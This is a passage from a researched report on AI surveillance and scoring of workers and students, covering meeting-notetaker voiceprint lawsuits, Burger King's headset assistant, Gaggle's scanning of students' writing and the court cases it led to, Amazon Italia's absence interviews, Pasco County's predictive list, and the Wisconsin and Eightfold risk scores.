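Her case depends on whether Fireflies created a voiceprint of her, which no court has established. She infers that it did partly from a transcript that attributed statements to her, but Fireflies could have attributed them using the meeting platform's account names. Her better evidence is that Fireflies advertises that it can tell speakers apart in "meetings and audio files". An uploaded audio file usually has no account names, so the software would have to compare voices. Even then, Fireflies could argue that it distinguishes speakers without being able to recognise them later.

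In a second case, filed in March 2026, Ethan Fricker alleged that Fireflies collected his voiceprint in meetings he attended while working for Power Kiosk, according to Top Class Actions (2026). If an employer chose the notetaker, a worker like him would have had little say. A third suit, also against Fireflies, is in federal court in California. All three were pending on 12 August 2026, when Barnes & Thornburg noted that no court had ruled on the merits.

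Meeting platforms themselves have since faced voiceprint claims. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) reports a similar suit over Zoom's built-in assistant. All of these claims are allegations.

### Otter and the third-party question

In February 2025, Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting where another participant was using Otter. In August he filed *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc.* (2025) in California. He alleges that Otter asks only the host for permission, and that if the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting platform, it asks no one. A setting that notifies participants before a meeting is off by default.

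Brewer also objects to what Otter does with the recordings. Otter states in its privacy policy that it trains its AI on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that may contain personal information. It also tells account holders to make sure they have permission from co-workers and others. Brewer argues that this shifts Otter's own legal duty onto its customers, and points out that a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording.

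The court combined his case with three others. One alleged that Otter collected voiceprints in Illinois without written consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025). ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the combined complaint also alleges that Otter uses voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings. That is a stronger biometric claim than separating speakers within a single call.

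Otter answered that it can't be an outsider intercepting the conversation because it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. It also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. The first argument matters because federal wiretap law generally permits recording if one party consents, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation and also prohibits outsiders from intercepting communications. The argument depends on whether Otter is merely the host's tool, like a tape recorder, or acts for itself, which would make it more like an outsider listening in.

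In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai proceed, including those under federal and California wiretap law and BIPA, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She found it plausible that recording and keeping private conversations without consent had injured the plaintiffs. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the eavesdropping claim survived because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models.

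Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Some plaintiffs had not given enough detail to show that they could reasonably expect privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). That requirement could be a problem for workers, since a large staff meeting is less obviously private than a conversation with a doctor. The ruling doesn't establish that Otter broke the law.

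On Lee's reasoning, a notetaker company that never used recordings for its own purposes would have a better defence to the eavesdropping claim. This restriction would keep workers' conversations out of the company's training data, but a manager could still search a year of transcripts for everything an employee had said.

The consent problem is worse with Granola, another notetaker, because it takes sound directly from the user's computer and no extra participant appears in the meeting. A class action filed in July 2026 quotes its website as promising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that Granola offers chat messages and video watermarks to notify others, but that customers have to enable them. By default, some subscription plans let Granola use anonymised meeting data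 to improve its models, and people without accounts can't opt out. Granola states that it doesn't save audio, but a transcript preserves most of what a colleague would want to keep private.

### Burger King's headset assistant

In February 2026 Burger King was testing an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Patty uses technology from OpenAI and speaks to staff through their headsets. It answers questions about recipes and warns managers when a drinks machine runs low. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Patty can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers.

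The company told NBC News that the system doesn't listen to all employees' conversations. It starts when a customer pulls up to order and stops when the car drives away, according to NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*. Managers see aggregate figures on how often staff use such phrases and summaries of service at the restaurant (eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness*). They can also ask the assistant how friendly their restaurant is.

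Burger King calls this a coaching tool and denies "scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". A figure for the whole restaurant gives workers some protection, but it may not hide much on a quiet afternoon when one person takes all the drive-through orders. If managers can see results by the hour, they can use the staff rota to identify that person. Myndoor's stress reports have the same weakness, but Burger King's system also lacks a minimum group of ten.

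Counting phrases is also a crude measure of friendliness, because it includes a bored "thank you" but misses a joke that makes a regular customer laugh. Burger King's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, has said the company is "iterating" on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*. That might help the system recognise the joke, but it would then also assess how workers sound. In Europe, this could fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work.

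The Jerusalem Post reported that the company planned to extend the wider platform to 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of 2026. No regulator or court has made a finding about Patty, and most of what is known about managers' access comes from the company.

### Aggression detectors in schools

Some American schools have installed microphones with software designed to detect aggression before a fight starts. The software analyses vocal qualities such as pitch and roughness but doesn't analyse the meaning of words, so it can't distinguish a threat from a joke.

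In 2019, the news organisation ProPublica tested a sound detector from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence with high school students. The detector reacted to coughing, laughter and cheering. Loud discussion often set it off too, and so did a clip of the comedian Gilbert Gottfried, who was known for his grating voice. But it often missed girls' high-pitched shrieks. A school couldn't fix both problems just by adjusting the sensitivity, because lowering it would mean fewer alarms about coughs but more missed screams.

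Sound Intelligence's chief executive, Derek van der Vorst, acknowledged that the software registers rough tones as aggressive and would sometimes misjudge innocent behaviour. He was more worried about missing signs of violence. A missed attack is certainly worse than a false alarm, but a school has to deal with many more false alarms. Suppose each detector assesses the sound every ten seconds over a seven-hour day and is wrong once in 1,000 times:

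(7 × 3,600 / 10) / 1,000 ≈ 2.5

With 20 detectors, the school would have about 50 false alarms a day. Staff would soon ignore the alarms or keep confronting pupils for laughing.

ProPublica's tests are strong evidence about that product in 2019, but current detectors may perform better. A European school would have to consider whether detecting aggression from voices falls under the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions or under its safety exception.

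### A bathroom sensor that could listen in

Schools also put sensors in toilets and changing rooms, where they can't use cameras. These sensors detect e-cigarette vapour, and some have microphones to pick up shouting, gunshots or calls for help. Manufacturers say the sensors protect privacy because they analyse sound without recording it.

In August 2025 Wired reported that two security researchers had found weaknesses in one widely sold sensor, the Halo 3C from Motorola Solutions. One of the researchers was a teenager who had come across the device on his school's network. They showed that an intruder could take control of the sensor and turn it into a listening device. Motorola Solutions said it had developed a software update to fix the weaknesses and was working with customers to install it.

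The researchers demonstrated what an intruder could do, but their work doesn't show that anyone had eavesdropped on pupils. It does undermine the assurance that such sensors can't record conversations, because that assurance depended on software an intruder could change. An update restores the protection only where schools install it, and only until someone finds another weakness. A vape sensor without a microphone couldn't detect shouting or gunshots, but an intruder couldn't use it to listen to pupils.

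## Scanning what students write

Some American schools use microphones to listen for fights, but far more scan what pupils type on school accounts, both in class and at home. School staff read what the software flags. Pupils rarely get to choose whether they are scanned, unlike the office workers who could decide whether to switch on Myndoor's plug-in. The best-documented service is Gaggle. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that about 1,500 school districts were using Gaggle in 2025 to monitor roughly six million students.

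### The path of one document

Suppose a 15-year-old writes a short story for English class in which the narrator wants to die. She types it at home in Google Docs, using her school account.

The school has connected Gaggle to that account. The software scans email, including subject lines and attachments, as well as Google Drive files, chats and calendar entries, according to *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs’ Opposition* (2025), which the digital rights group EFF filed in an Arizona lawsuit.

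A machine-learning algorithm looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence. It flags her story, and Gaggle sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. The reviewer can recognise an obvious joke or quotation, but probably knows nothing about the pupil or her homework. Gaggle says trained safety professionals do the reviews, while students suing a Kansas school district allege that the company outsources them to contractors.

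If the reviewer thinks the story might be serious, Gaggle alerts someone at the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, the company may ask police to check on the pupil at home. Otherwise a school official decides whether to speak to her, call her parents or involve the police. By then, at least two adults have read a story she wrote for her English teacher. The rival products GoGuardian and Securly offer human review as an optional extra, so schools that don't buy it have to sort through the flags themselves.

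Deleting the story might not help her, because Gaggle also sells a browser tool that captures searches, social media posts, drafts and text that a student never sends. Using her own laptop might not help either. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, told families that Gaggle "cannot and does not monitor personal devices", but students there say it flagged emails they sent from their own phones through school Gmail accounts, according to Kansas Press Association's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* (2025). Both statements can be true, because Gaggle monitors the school account on whatever device a student uses.

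Gaggle can also remove what it flags. In Lawrence it deleted pictures from students' Google Drives and, according to the students, stopped emails from being delivered. It saves a screenshot of the activity that triggered each alert, so the company may keep a copy of work that a student has lost.

Parents often don't know that schools scan what their children write. Bryan and Lurye report that Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma had used Gaggle since 2016, but one father found out only when he asked if his daughter could bring her own laptop to school. The district refused his request.

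### Why most flags are false alarms

Dangerous messages are much rarer than exam cheating, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a service scans 500,000 items a day, and five of them are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 499,495 | 499,995 |

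The software correctly clears 99.9% of harmless items, but only about one in 112 of the items it flags is dangerous. It also misses a dangerous item every two days on average.

Human reviewers improve these figures considerably. If they dismiss 95% of the false alarms and pass on every real one, schools receive about 25 false alarms a day and 4.5 true ones, so about 85% of the alerts are still false. Reviewers will also sometimes dismiss a real alarm, especially if more than 99 of every 100 items they see are harmless.

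Better software could reduce false alarms, but for half its flags to be real before human review, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 111,000. A language model that recognises homework and jokes might come closer to this rate than a list of keywords. Some errors would remain, because a pupil's poem about suicide and a real cry for help can contain the same words.

### Lawrence, Kansas

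The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* (2025). Public records and a lawsuit have since made the district's use of Gaggle the best-documented case of text monitoring in schools.

The Associated Press obtained the district's alert data through a records request. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, triggered an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Education Next's *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* reports that staff questioned another student about an email to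 her grandmother that included the words "I wanted to kill", until she explained that she meant a fly.

The count also partly supports the district. Officials didn't dismiss the other 400 or so alerts, about one in three, and they say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. One in three is much higher than the rate in the illustration, partly because Gaggle's reviewers had presumably already removed many mistakes. Officials may also have counted milder worries, such as an unhappy pupil who was in no danger.

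Gaggle also flagged pictures by members of a photography class for nudity and deleted them from the students' Google Drives. Staff called the students to the principal's office, but some had copies on their own devices, which showed that the alert was false. Education Next reports that two students were accused of uploading child pornography, although the people in the pictures were fully clothed. A student without a copy would have struggled to defend herself because the software had deleted the evidence. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

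Student journalists had another concern, because they kept confidential reporting material in school accounts. In spring 2024 they noticed that Gaggle was quarantining work for the school newspaper, *The Budget*. As a test, Torkzaban emailed the paper's adviser to say she was worried about her own mental health. According to the students' complaint, the adviser never received the message. If Torkzaban had needed help, the adult she chose to tell would not have known, though Gaggle might have alerted someone else.

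Administrators agreed that April to exempt the journalists from monitoring, but the students allege the administrators never did. A lawyer for the students demanded on 31 May 2024 that the district stop, and the district refused. The school board renewed the contract on 8 July, according to The Budget (2025).

### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued in August 2025. They allege that the monitoring violates the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and its Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. They also allege that when a student requested records about Gaggle, Gaggle blocked the district's reply because of words in the records, and that in April 2025 Gaggle seized a student's email to his parents.

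The district denies censoring anyone. It argues that students can't reasonably expect privacy on platforms the school provides, and that its searches were justified, consensual or a response to special circumstances such as emergencies. It also cites the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that requires schools taking certain federal internet subsidies to filter web access and monitor minors online. The Act only partly supports the district's argument, because Congress specified that it doesn't require schools to track any identifiable person's internet use. The claim of consent is doubtful for the same reasons as with face recognition in schools.

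The Gaggle contract ended in summer 2025, and the district switched to a similar service, ManagedMethods, without an announcement or a board vote. The change became public when the district's lawyers cited it as a reason to dismiss the case. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument, writing that the district had "not ceased or altered" the conduct the students were challenging, apart from changing suppliers. According to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*, the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue. Vratil removed the school board and two administrators from the case. She also dismissed graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring, because the district no longer monitors them.

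The students have won a separate dispute over public records. In October 2025 they requested contracts and internal messages about the switch to ManagedMethods. The district acknowledged the request but produced nothing for months. It said there could be about 10,000 documents, which would cost almost $13,000 to process, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). Vratil ruled in April that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act, and in June that it had not acted in good faith. On 27 July she ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*, 2026), which together equal about 70% of the price of the original Gaggle contract.

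This judgment concerns secrecy about the monitoring. Vratil has not decided whether the monitoring itself is constitutional, and the court has scheduled a jury trial for January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). Max Kautsch, a Kansas First Amendment lawyer, expects the outcome to depend largely on how closely the monitoring served student safety. If he is right, the intercepted emails and deleted photographs could matter more than the total number of alerts.

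### Vancouver's unprotected screenshots

Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked Vancouver Public Schools, in Washington state, what kinds of writing set off Gaggle's alerts. Officials sent records containing links to the company's screenshots, without realising that anyone with a link could open them. This gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with no names removed.

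Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and heartbreak. One had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her, and a gay teenager had described homophobic parents in an online diary. These texts would otherwise have been scattered across thousands of accounts, but Gaggle had picked out the most personal ones and stored copies together, where a single mistake could expose them all.

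The district apologised. Gaggle changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged into a Gaggle account can open a screenshot. The company says the links must work without a login until then because school contacts often receive urgent alerts on their phones late at night. Speed matters when a child may be suicidal, but contacts could stay logged in on their phones, so Gaggle may not need to leave the links open.

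The documents also show that Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in the year to October 2024, roughly one in ten of those enrolled. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics the share was about one in four, perhaps because pupils there have more problems than others, or because they write more fiction. Staff called one pupil there, Bryn Foster, to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe but that it could be "a bit much".

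### Pupils outed by an alert

At least six students in the Vancouver screenshots had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender, so the alerts may have outed them to school officials. The software can reveal a student's sexuality without searching for it. For example, a teenager who writes that he wants to hurt himself may explain that his parents would reject him for being gay, and the alert then includes that explanation.

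If the school then calls his parents, it may tell the people he is afraid of. An advocate for LGBTQ+ people told the school board in Durham, North Carolina, that this had happened there after a self-harm alert, and that the student's family was not supportive. Another Durham student disclosed something private in an assignment about mental health after the teacher promised confidentiality, but Gaggle alerted school officials. A classmate said that nobody in the room, including the teacher, knew the school was testing the software.

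Most Durham staff who answered surveys found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted to stop using it in 2023 because it risked outing students and damaging their trust in adults. The evidence for the outing is the advocate's account.

### Arrests and involuntary examinations

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

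Her parents allege in a lawsuit that they couldn't speak to her until the next day and that officers interrogated and strip-searched her. Her mother says she spent the night in a cell. A court put the girl under house arrest for eight weeks, made her undergo a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Her mother called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed it wasn't a threat.

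Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which made it hard for staff to treat the message as a bad joke. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school had not used the software as the company intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But Gaggle sells its service in states with such laws, so it can foresee that schools will report some of its alerts to the police.

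Police may also respond to an alert about a child's mental health. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases ended in involuntary hospitalisation. A Florida law, the Baker Act, lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. An evaluation may have saved some of these children, but we can't tell from the total how many needed one. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

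### A deleted joke in Arizona

*Merrill v. Marana Unified School District* concerns whether a school can punish a student for something he typed at home and never sent. The student, whom court papers call N.M., was a sophomore at Marana High School in Arizona. Before school on 9 October 2024, he began an email to his teacher about a low grade. Arizona Agenda, citing the family's complaint, reports that he typed several jokes and read them to his mother. In the last, he wrote that he would "shoot up da skool" unless he got a better grade. She told him to delete it, and he did.

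Gaggle had already captured the draft, and the principal phoned about an hour later. N.M.'s mother explained that she had been with him and that he was joking. The principal still suspended him for ten days and asked for a longer suspension. The district initially approved 45 days, then reduced the punishment to nine after weeks of appeals, when he had already served 11. The family's lawyer points out that students can't appeal a suspension of less than ten days to the school board.

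The family sued in federal court, claiming violations of N.M.'s right to free speech and his Fourteenth Amendment right to due process. They allege that the principal never spoke to him before suspending him and that a hearing officer questioned him for less than a minute. The district asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Education Next, the case was still before the trial court in September 2026, so there is no ruling yet on whether the suspension was lawful.

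The court will have to apply two Supreme Court decisions. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969) the justices allowed schools to punish speech on campus if it substantially disrupts school or invades other people's rights. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021) they gave schools less power over speech off campus, and sided with a student who had lost her place on the cheerleading squad over a vulgar weekend post on Snapchat. They reasoned that a school with full authority both on and off campus would control everything a student says all day. But they declined to rule that *Tinker* never applies off campus, Education Week (2021) reported.

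Marana's district argues that N.M. was in effect on campus because he used a school laptop and a school account. By that reasoning, the same joke written in a paper notebook at the same kitchen table would have been off campus. EFF asked the court to reject such a rule because students could never escape school authority while using school devices or accounts. The rule would also affect poorer students most, since they are less likely to have another computer. About a quarter of Marana's students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

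The district could win without that rule. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona, has upheld a student's expulsion over off-campus social media posts because they had a sufficient link to school (Daily Journal). A threat to shoot people at school clearly has such a link. The timing also helps the district, because a month earlier a 14-year-old had killed four people at a high school in Georgia, and the principal had warned families that jokes about school violence could lead to suspension or expulsion.

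N.M.'s lawyers answer that nobody believed the threat. The school did not evacuate or lock down, and it let him in to take a standardised test. According to the complaint, nobody asked about his mental health or access to guns when he returned. Unlike a social media post, his draft would have reached no one at school without Gaggle.

The phone call was a sensible way to check the threat, because the principal couldn't tell from a screenshot that the boy was joking with his mother. But once his mother had explained, the school needed another reason to suspend him. The court could find the suspension unconstitutional while accepting that the school was entitled to read the draft.

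### Does monitoring prevent deaths?

Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored online to "a digital playground without fences or recess monitors". He argues that school computers are the wrong place for unlimited self-expression, because a school may be liable if a student carries out a threat. Staff who use the software often agree that it helps. A Vancouver counsellor called it good at catching suicide and self-harm, though students find ways around it once they know about it. Another said that even a false alarm can lead her to meet a pupil she doesn't know.

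Some individual cases are persuasive. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages for Gaggle to flag, knowing that staff would read them. The former superintendent described this as the student's way of asking for help. The student knew about the monitoring and chose to use it, unlike most of the pupils whose private writing ended up in the Vancouver files.

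Gaggle claims to have helped save thousands of lives, but outsiders can't verify the figure. A pupil who survives after an alert prompts the school to intervene might have survived anyway, since most young people who write about suicide don't go on to kill themselves. To know how many deaths the software prevented, researchers would need to compare similar schools with and without it.

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reported in 2023 that there was only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Nobody had comprehensively studied monitoring's effect on suicide prevention, so this lack of evidence doesn't show that monitoring fails.

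One district's figures can't show whether monitoring reduces suicides. If 10 in every 100,000 students died by suicide each year, a district of Vancouver's size, with about 22,000 students, would expect roughly two deaths a year, so a year with none could easily be chance. Among six million students, the same rate would mean about 600 deaths a year. That total would typically vary by about 25 from year to year by chance, so a 10% reduction, or 60 deaths, could be visible. Researchers could compare districts that started monitoring in different years, if companies and schools shared the dates and the researchers accounted for other changes, such as the pandemic.

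An alert helps only if someone responds to it well. Owasso received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. The US Department of Education later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Vancouver's latest Gaggle contract cost $328,036 for three school years, which the reporters put at about the cost of one extra counsellor. A study comparing districts that bought Gaggle with districts that hired counsellors instead would be more useful to a school board than a count of alerts.

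## Profiles and risk scores of students and workers

Gaggle reacts to a single message, while other systems combine months or years of records, such as absences, grades and past jobs, into a score for a person who may never have done anything alarming. A bad score often leads staff to question or watch that person more closely, which adds new records to the file.

### From scattered records to a score

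To score students or workers, an organisation first has to link its records. A school may keep attendance, punishments and grades in separate databases and join them by pupil number. Software then turns each record into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. People choose the weights in a simple formula, while a machine learning program finds the weights that best fit what happened to earlier pupils or workers.

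One common model, logistic regression, converts the weighted sum z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose a school predicts dropping out with a logistic model, z = −3 + 0.1 × absences + 0.8 × suspensions + 0.5 × changes of school. A pupil with ten absences, one suspension and one change of school has z = −0.7, a risk of about 33%. Without the suspension, her risk would be 18%. If a teacher suspended her unfairly, he also nearly doubled her score, and a counsellor who sees only "33%" cannot tell that an unfair suspension raised it.

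### The Bradford Factor

Some employers score absence with a much simpler formula, the Bradford Factor:

B = S² × D

S is the number of separate spells of absence and D is the total number of days, usually over a year. Ten days off can produce very different scores:

| Absences | S | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten days | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Two of five days | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Five of two days | 5 | 10 | 250 |
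| Ten of one day | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

The score comes from a formula, not machine learning. Employers use it because short, unplanned absences are harder to cover than one long one, and because they suspect that short absences are less often genuine. But the score ignores the cause of an absence, so a worker whose chronic illness flares up for a day at a time will score far higher than a colleague who takes one long absence for a broken leg.

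The formula can also give workers a worse score for coming back early. A worker who stays home for five days with flu scores 5. If she returns after three days, relapses and misses two more, she has still missed five days, but in two spells, so she scores 20.

### Absence interviews at Amazon Italia

Amazon Italia Logistica used the Bradford Factor at its warehouse in Passo Corese, north-east of Rome, which has about 1,822 employees. The Garante inspected the site from 9 to 12 February 2026 after press reports about Amazon's warehouses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, the labour inspectorate and the financial police took part in the investigation, which also covered a warehouse in Castel San Giovanni.

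Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) describes an internal platform, connected to the attendance system, that prompted managers to hold a "welcome back" conversation after any unscheduled absence. Once a month, the platform also calculated Bradford Factor absence scores and used them to recommend interviews with particular workers. It sent prompts for birthdays and work anniversaries too, and managers could call workers in without a prompt. Managers asked the questions themselves and typed a short note into the worker's record after each conversation.

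The inspectors exported the notes for the whole warehouse. Managers had recorded that one worker had Crohn's disease, another a pacemaker and a third a herniated disc. They wrote about a terminally ill father, a sister's brain tumour, a separation and a couple trying for another baby. They also recorded hobbies, noting that one worker had practised the bass guitar for 30 years.

Other notes were about strikes. One manager described a worker as a committed trade unionist whose behaviour needed monitoring, and another wrote that a worker had used a strike "as an excuse not to come to work". A third wrote that a worker's strike absences had stopped after their last conversation. That note shows why a worker might feel pressure in such an interview, though it doesn't prove that the manager pressed the worker to stop striking.

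Many of these conversations may have been friendly. Workers probably volunteered some of the details to explain absences, and a manager who knows about a bad back can find someone lighter work. But Amazon kept the notes throughout a person's employment and for up to ten years afterwards. If a worker mentioned a family illness in her first month and left after five years, Amazon could still have the note 15 years after the conversation. France's highest administrative court had found 31 days too long for Amazon to keep its scanner indicators.

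Operations managers could open the records of every worker at their site, and development teams could see the raw personal data. Employee support was the only role whose access was limited to the conversations its staff had to conduct.

The inspectors also found four cameras with "BATHROOM" in their names, pointed towards the entrances to toilets and a rest area. People going in were identifiable even though software masked part of the picture. After a worker reported that a security guard had entered one of the toilets, Amazon itself identified the guard. The company said the cameras protected corridors and routes to emergency exits, but other nearby cameras already covered those places. Amazon switched on the mask for one of the four cameras only after 22 December 2025, 13 months after it had moved a vending machine into that camera's view.

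### The order and Amazon's response

On 24 February 2026 the Garante ordered Amazon to immediately stop processing the notes and to stop using the four cameras. Amazon also had to check every other site with the same platform and report back within seven days. The Garante relied on the Italian ban on employers collecting information irrelevant to a worker's job, which it later also applied to Myndoor's stress reports. It also found breaches of the GDPR's principles of lawfulness, data minimisation and storage limitation.

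The order is narrower than the headline of Reuters' *Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026) suggests. It covers the offending notes and the cameras, but not the absence score. Managers can still receive a prompt and hold the interview, as long as they don't write down what the worker says about her illness or union.

The Garante, as regulator, made this finding in an urgent measure, without first giving Amazon the usual notice of the alleged violations. The evidence is still strong, because the inspectors took the notes from Amazon's own system. Amazon told Reuters that it was examining the measure "with the utmost attention". The measure did not include a fine, and the Garante left any further decision until the end of its investigation.

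### Pasco County's list of future offenders

In November 2020 Neil Bedi and Kathleen McGrory of the Tampa Bay Times reported that the Pasco County Sheriff's Office in Florida kept a list of 420 schoolchildren it thought might become criminals. To identify them, the office combined the school district's data on grades, attendance and discipline with the state's child welfare records and its own police files. A D or an F could count against a child, as could having been abused. The office did not tell the children or their parents.

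The use of abuse records is especially troubling. A child might tell a teacher about violence at home to get protection, and the report would then help mark her as a possible offender. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, this clearly breaches the terms on which the child shared the information.

The sheriff's office said it used the list to offer pupils mentoring and support. The school superintendent said he hadn't known that the office was using the data to predict crime. The reporters' investigation is good evidence of how the list worked, because they had the office's own intelligence manual, but it is weaker evidence of what happened to the 420 pupils.

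More is known about a related programme for people the office considered likely to reoffend, some of them under 18. The office gave them points for arrests, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being suspects. Deputies then visited the people with the highest scores. The Tampa Bay Times found that deputies went to the home of one 15-year-old, Rio Wojtecki, at least 21 times in about four months.

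Visits like these can produce records that appear to confirm the score that prompted them. Suppose two boys each break 20 minor rules in a year. Officers notice 5% of the first boy's offences but 25% of the second's, because they visit his home so often. The first boy ends the year with one new record and the second with five, although they broke the same number of rules. If the office then recalculates its scores, the second boy looks much more dangerous.

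In 2021 the US Department of Education opened an investigation into the sharing of pupils' records, and the school district and the sheriff agreed to restrict deputies' access to them. Four residents sued separately over the home visits. In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled with them for $105,000 and admitted that the visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights. The admission makes this settlement much stronger evidence than most, but covers only the visits, not the list of pupils.

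### Wisconsin's dropout predictor

In 2012, Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, a machine-learning system that estimates whether middle-school pupils will graduate on time. It uses test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race. Schools receive a label for each pupil, such as "high risk", and are supposed to use it to offer help.

In April 2023, Todd Feathers reported for the news site The Markup that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. The state's own 2021 analysis had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for white pupils.

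The first figure is consistent with accurate predictions. If a state flags pupils who each have a 75% chance of graduating, about three in four of them will graduate even if every probability is correct. Flagging them may be sensible, since they are less likely than their classmates to graduate and extra tutoring does little harm. But a teacher who reads "high risk" may assume that a pupil will probably fail, and expect less of her.

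The racial gap is harder to defend. Two pupils whose records give z = −1.5 in the earlier formula each have a risk of 18%. If the model adds 0.7 to z for one pupil's race, her risk rises to 31%, and a school that flags everyone above 25% will flag her but not her classmate. Removing race from the formula wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because the model would still use suspensions and family income, which differ between racial groups.

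A spokeswoman for the state education department told The Markup that the analysis wasn't racist and that its results reflected a racist education system. Those results could help direct money to schools that need it, but they don't justify labelling a particular child. Nearly two years after its own analysis, the department had not told schools about the disparities, and The Markup found no sign that it had changed the algorithm. Teachers therefore kept receiving the labels without knowing which students they were least reliable for.

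Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied almost a decade of the state's data. They found that the system accurately ranked pupils by risk and might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, though they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts. In Europe this would matter to the test of necessity, because the state has little reason to put a risk score in each child's file if a school-level measure works as well.

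### Eightfold's hidden applicant scores

Job applicants can also have scores they never see. Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web pages run by the hiring software company Eightfold AI. She got no interview. On 20 January 2026, she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California.

Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, describe how the company produces its "Match Score", relying largely on its own publications:

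1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's profile. It can detect that a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
2. The software calculates features such as the overlap in skills, how well the applicant's past and predicted future job titles fit the post, and how closely she resembles people who have done the job well.
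3. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines these features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and ranks the applicants.

Eightfold describes the result as a match between a person and a particular job, not a general rating of the person. According to the complaint, the company says it ranks candidates by "likelihood of success". But its marketing lists who got interviews, offers or jobs among the outcomes in its training data. A model trained on these outcomes may be better at predicting whom recruiters will choose than who will do the work well. If employers read only the top applications, as the plaintiffs allege, the model gets little data showing that it ranked a good applicant too low.

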